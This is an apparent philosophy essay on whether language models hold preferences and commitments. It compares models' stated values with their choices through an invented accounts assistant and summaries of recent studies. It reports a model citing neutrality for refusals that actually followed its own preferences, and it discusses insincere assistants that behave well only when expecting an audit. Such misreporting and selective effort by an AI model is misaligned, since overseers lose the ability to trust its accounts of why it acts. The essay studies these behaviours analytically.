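Even if a model's preferences change with its persona, it doesn't follow that its commitments bind the persona. Suppose the assistant promises to check an invoice, and the employee then asks it to play a careless bookkeeper for a training exercise. An actor who has promised to collect his daughter still has to do so after playing Macbeth. By analogy, the assistant's promise should bind the conversation and still hold after the role-play ends. A general value such as "accuracy before speed" fits the default persona better, because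 staff expect it in every conversation. These choices aren't arbitrary, but they depend on what people want to hold the assistant to.

### From claims to goals

Muhammad, Sambrotta, and Arai and Tsugawa discuss whether models make claims, give reasons or produce meaningful sentences. Applying their conclusions to goals is an inference that relies on Brandom's further view that a preference expressed in words is a commitment. Someone who thinks preferences are inner rankings can agree that a model asserts nothing and still say that the model, like a cat, has goals.

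The ability to make claims would not be enough for having a goal either. Brandom also requires that a competent agent who acknowledges a commitment to do something will normally do it. A model that only answered exam questions might be committed to thousands of factual claims without being committed to any course of action. The accounts assistant can open invoices, so it is at least able to do what it says it will do.

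LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that people can't robustly align an AI system's values with their own unless they can communicate with it in language. Parents pass on values to children partly by talking to them, and language lets people describe a goal as precisely as they need to. But LaCroix uses "values" to mean an AI system's *objective function*, the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes, so a system could acquire values in that sense through conversation without being committed to them.

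Fenoglio applies Brandom directly to AI goals. He holds that systems which plan and use tools have no goals of their own, because people set their objectives and answer for the results. On this view, alignment means designing constraints, since the systems have no goals to bring into line with ours. He says that in the Hugging Face attack, the models took a route nobody had specified in pursuing the objective they had been given.

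The origin of an objective doesn't determine whose goal it is. An auditor whose manager tells her to look for errors has the goal of finding errors, although she didn't choose it. Fenoglio therefore has to rely on his argument about position, which concerns goals only in the normative sense. Whoever designs the constraints still has to predict what the agents will pursue, and knowing that they were interested in the scorer is more useful for that than knowing that they had no standing to want anything.

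## What does it mean when a model's statements and choices differ?

The accounts assistant is invented, but researchers have found similar mismatches in real language models. They use one set of prompts to ask a model what it values and another to give it choices, then compare the answers. A mismatch could mean that the model has failed to act on a value it holds, or only that the two sets of prompts covered different things.

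### Did the questions ask about the same thing?

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general yes-or-no questions and ten paraphrases of each, and counted how often a model endorsed a principle. They then described specific situations and counted how often the model chose the option that fitted the principle. The gap between a model's statements and its choices is the difference between these two frequencies. For example, a model that endorses a principle in nine of ten paraphrases but follows it in half of the situations has a gap of 0.4. The average gap was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

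These gaps are large, but they probably don't separate what a model says it prefers from what it chooses. One general question is whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner. The model then plays Peter, who must choose between Veronica, who earns more, and Flora, who is better looking. A model could say that people care most about looks and still have Peter choose Veronica, because the first answer is a claim about people and the second is a decision in a made-up role. Another question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. In the follow-up, the model must choose "she" or "he" for an engineer, with no neutral option.

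The situations, such as Peter meeting Flora or a car crash, are also hypothetical, and the model only answers questions about them. By the definitions used here, these "revealed" preferences are stated preferences about specific cases, so Gu and colleagues mostly compared general statements with specific ones.

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with their choices in the same situations. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 values into 7,392 cases. In each case, a model said whether it agreed with the value, then picked one of two described actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it. In a case about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" but picked the action that involved making decisions for a team and enforcing deadlines.

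Shen and colleagues measure agreement between a model's two answers with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The answers differed in only 14% to 19% of cases, but the F1 scores were low, ranging from 0.179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. This is because F1 doesn't count cases where a model accepted the value both times, and those were the majority. Suppose a model accepts the value both times in 80 of 100 cases, rejects it both times in four, and gives conflicting answers in 16. Its answers match 84% of the time, but its F1 score is (2 × 4)/(2 × 4 + 16), or 0.33.

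Some of the remaining mismatches may come from the labels, since an action doesn't always reflect the value it's paired with. For example, a manager can enforce deadlines without valuing power over her team. A language model wrote the actions, and human annotators judged 88% of a sample correct.

The direction of the mismatches also differed between the models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a value and then acted on it. In 903 of its 1,106 mismatches, Claude Sonnet 4, like the accounts assistant, endorsed a value and then didn't act on it.

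People's statements and choices differ too. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write responses, each expressing one of ten values, such as security or tradition. Ten models and 47 people then chose between the responses and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation was calculated from only ten pairs of numbers, so the difference is too small to show that people are more consistent.

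When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four of the models to pick the response that best expressed it, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. The questionnaire may be the less reliable of the two measurements, because rewording the prompts changed the models' scores on it by 9.3% on average and their choices by only 2.5%. The two also measure slightly different things, since someone who cares deeply about tradition might still advise a stranger to leave the family business.

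### Can models say why they choose?

A stricter test is to check whether a model's choices match numbers it has stated. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave medical cases to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had an illness. In a separate prompt, it chose to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then fitted a logit model to find the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the choices.

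Suppose a model thinks that a patient has a 30% chance of being ill. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4 and a deferral costs 0.5, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing the illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- ruling it out: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2
- deferring: 0.5

The model should defer unless it says that a deferral is as bad as a false alarm, in which case it should diagnose the illness. A model that says this and then defers has either misdescribed its priorities or acted against them.

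When asked for their costs in general, the models gave figures that matched 24% to 58% of their decisions. The costs fitted from their choices matched 61% to 82%. The fitted costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues derived them from the same decisions they used to check them. But they had only three costs to adjust, so this advantage can't easily explain the result for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose stated costs matched 24% of its decisions and whose fitted costs matched 82%.

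The fitted costs may not have been the models' real priorities. When Yamin and colleagues put a model's own probability estimate into the prompt, the model deferred less often, so the fit assigned a higher cost to deferring. When they told the models which costs to use, the choices usually shifted in the right direction, but many shifted too little or too much, and some shifted the wrong way.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares the reasons language models give with the choices they make. In one example, a language model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni fitted a statistical model to 400 such problems and tested it on 100 others. The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the choices,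 but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the language model named only 61.0% of the time.

Close calls account for part of the gap between stated and inferred reasons. They differed in 42% of cases when the two most important attributes had similar weight, compared with 11% when one attribute clearly mattered most.

To find out whether the stated or the inferred attribute had more influence, Freedman and Toni removed information from the prompt in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. The models therefore tended to name an attribute that affected the choice, but not the one that affected it most. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

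### Do stated preferences affect other behaviour?

If a preference guides a model, it should affect more than the model's answers about its preferences. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models which they preferred in every pairing of 72 donation recipients. In separate conversations, a user asked which recipient in each pair to give money to. The rankings from the two questions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The correlations are high partly because the questions are so similar. The user also said the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own preferences.

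All five models were more likely to refuse to give advice when they ranked the recipients low. One of them gave the need to stay neutral as its reason for about nine in ten refusals, even though its refusals depended on which recipients it preferred.

Slama and colleagues found much weaker effects on the quality of the models' work. They gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required planning and tools.

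Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions, described earlier, gave a similar result. None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable improvement when a win would fund an outcome the model ranked highly. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Even when a win would save 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than when nothing was at stake.

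One reader of *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's LessWrong post about the study, suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the models had written worse when the same prompts included harmful causes, and that they had rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. The first point isn't decisive, because training against harmful requests could affect a model's writing even if it thought the sponsor was fictional.

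Evidence from other work is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depends on who receives the money, so some preferences may affect effort. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard survey-style tasks than in strategic games.

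A model's preferences thus seem to carry over well to its advice, less well to strategic play, and only occasionally to how hard it works. A firm that asked its AI assistant about accuracy would learn what advice the assistant was likely to give on the subject, but not how often it would check an invoice.

### 95 statements and 30 choices

Suppose the firm tests a new version of its accounts assistant. In 100 prompts, staff ask whether accuracy or speed matters more, and the assistant says accuracy 95 times. They also give it 100 choices between checking the invoices and reading the summary, and it checks the invoices 30 times. A Bradley-Terry model gives the following results:

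| Data | Accuracy | Speed | Utility of accuracy relative to speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements | 95 | 5 | ln(95/5) = 2.94 |
| Choices | 30 | 70 | ln(30/70) = −0.85 |
| Both together | 125 | 75 | ln(125/75) = 0.51 |

Combining the data gives a gap of 0.51, which predicts that the assistant will favour accuracy 62.5% of the time in both settings. That is far below the rate in its statements and far above the rate in its choices. On the revealed-preference account, which uses the choices, the assistant prefers speed by 0.85.

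On the normative account, the first question is whether the assistant's statement binds it when it chooses. Suppose it does, perhaps because the firm has the assistant read its stated priorities at the start of every conversation. Each of the 70 quick picks may then be a failure, though some may be excusable. In 25 cases, a customer was waiting on the phone, and the assistant was also committed to answering callers within a minute. In another ten, it had good evidence that the summary was up to date, so reading it didn't sacrifice accuracy. Excluding these 35 cases leaves 35 failures.

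A defender of revealed preference can use the same information to set aside those 35 excusable picks. In the remaining picks, the assistant checked the invoices 30 times and read the summary 35 times, which gives a gap of ln(30/35), or −0.15. She would conclude that the assistant is almost indifferent between accuracy and speed when there is no caller to answer and the summary may be out of date. But she would give the same −0.15 to an assistant that made identical choices and had told staff it didn't mind either way, even though none of that assistant's picks would be a failure.

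### Four explanations

The firm may have measured badly. If the test always listed the summary first, position bias could explain many of the times the assistant chose it. The assistant might also have believed that the summary was accurate, in which case it wasn't giving up accuracy for speed. The firm can check by varying the order and stating how long each option takes and how often it gives a wrong figure. It should also ask the assistant about the same task that it tests, for example "Should you check the invoice for this bill?" If the assistant now checks the invoices 90 times out of 100, there was little conflict between its statements and its choices.

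The assistant may instead have *two separate dispositions*. Training may have rewarded it for saying that accuracy matters and, on other occasions, for answering quickly, without connecting the two. To test this, the firm could train a copy of the assistant to say that speed comes first. If the copy still checks the invoices about 30 times out of 100, the original statement probably had little influence on the assistant's choices. Freedman and Toni's results suggest that statements and choices are not usually this separate in real models, since the reasons the models gave had some influence on what they chose.

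The assistant could also be *insincere*, meaning that it has one priority and claims to have another. A false statement alone doesn't establish this, because a model that has learned to say what pleases people needn't be hiding anything. The models that avoided unwelcome truths may have learned to do this. Insincerity would be more plausible if the assistant told staff that accuracy came first but told the program that schedules its work that speed did, or if it checked the invoices only when it expected an audit.

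Since an insincere statement still commits the speaker on Brandom's account, evidence of insincerity would make the 35 failures worse, not excuse them.

Finally, the assistant may have a *commitment that it doesn't keep*. It treats accuracy as binding but often fails to act on it, like a smoker who says he prefers health. If so, it should recognise its quick picks as lapses, offer an excuse only when it has one, and respond when somebody points out the conflict.

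### Pointing out the conflict

An employee could tell the assistant that it had said it put accuracy first but read the summary 70 times out of 100. The assistant might then change its choices, its statement, or neither. If it keeps saying "accuracy first" and reads the summary just as often, its disposition to say this is probably separate from its disposition to choose the summary, although an insincere assistant might behave the same way.

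If the assistant changes its statement, the new commitment applies only from then on, so its 35 failures last week still count as failures even if it says today that speed comes first.

An assistant that checks more invoices after an employee complains about unchecked ones may only be obeying, since the complaint shows what the employee wants. Zhou and Ackerman's models likewise wrote better when the prompt told them to try harder. The firm can distinguish obedience from commitment by making a false accusation, such as "You told us that speed comes first, but you checked the invoices 70 times." If the assistant apologises and starts reading the summary more often, it is following the latest hint. If it has access to the record and replies that it said the opposite, it is keeping track of its commitments.

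The firm should also look at later tasks where the assistant gets no reminder, and at tasks that nobody mentioned. An assistant committed to accuracy has a reason to check a delivery date against the contract as well as a bill against the invoice. If it gets better only at checking invoices, it may have learned a narrower rule from the complaint.

None of the studies described in this section ran this test. The nearest evidence is a remark by Gu and colleagues that a model asked a general question and its follow-ups in the same chat often tries to stay consistent with its earlier answer. They recommend a fresh chat for each prompt to avoid this consistency, but someone studying commitment would look for it. Gu and colleagues give no figures for it, however, and a model that merely continued the pattern of its previous answers would show the same consistency.

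### A trained apology

A behaviourist can object that developers could train the assistant to pass all these tests. They could reward it for saying "You're right, I should have checked the invoice" and for checking invoices from then on. The assistant would then have three dispositions instead of two: to praise accuracy, to read the summary, and to apologise and change course when someone complains. A utility function could describe the third by treating choices before and after a complaint as different options.

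Brandom can accept that the apology comes from a disposition. Parents train children to say sorry, and people who keep their promises are disposed to keep them, so the fact that an apology was trained doesn't show that it is empty. But an apology can also be right or wrong. The assistant has something to apologise for in 35 cases, but not in the 25 where it answered a waiting caller. If it apologises for all 70 quick picks, it has learned to respond to complaints rather than to its own failures.

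More training might correct this too, until the assistant apologised for exactly those 35 picks. But the developers would first have to decide which picks were failures, and they couldn't decide that by counting how often the assistant chose each option.

The behaviourist can reply that the developers' decision is one of their dispositions, and that the finished assistant has a very precise disposition to apologise. She and Brandom would then agree about everything the assistant will say and do, but they would still describe a fault differently. Suppose a later update stops the assistant from apologising for ten of the 35 picks. The behaviourist would say that its disposition had changed and that some staff were disposed to complain, whereas Brandom would say that the assistant still owed ten apologies.
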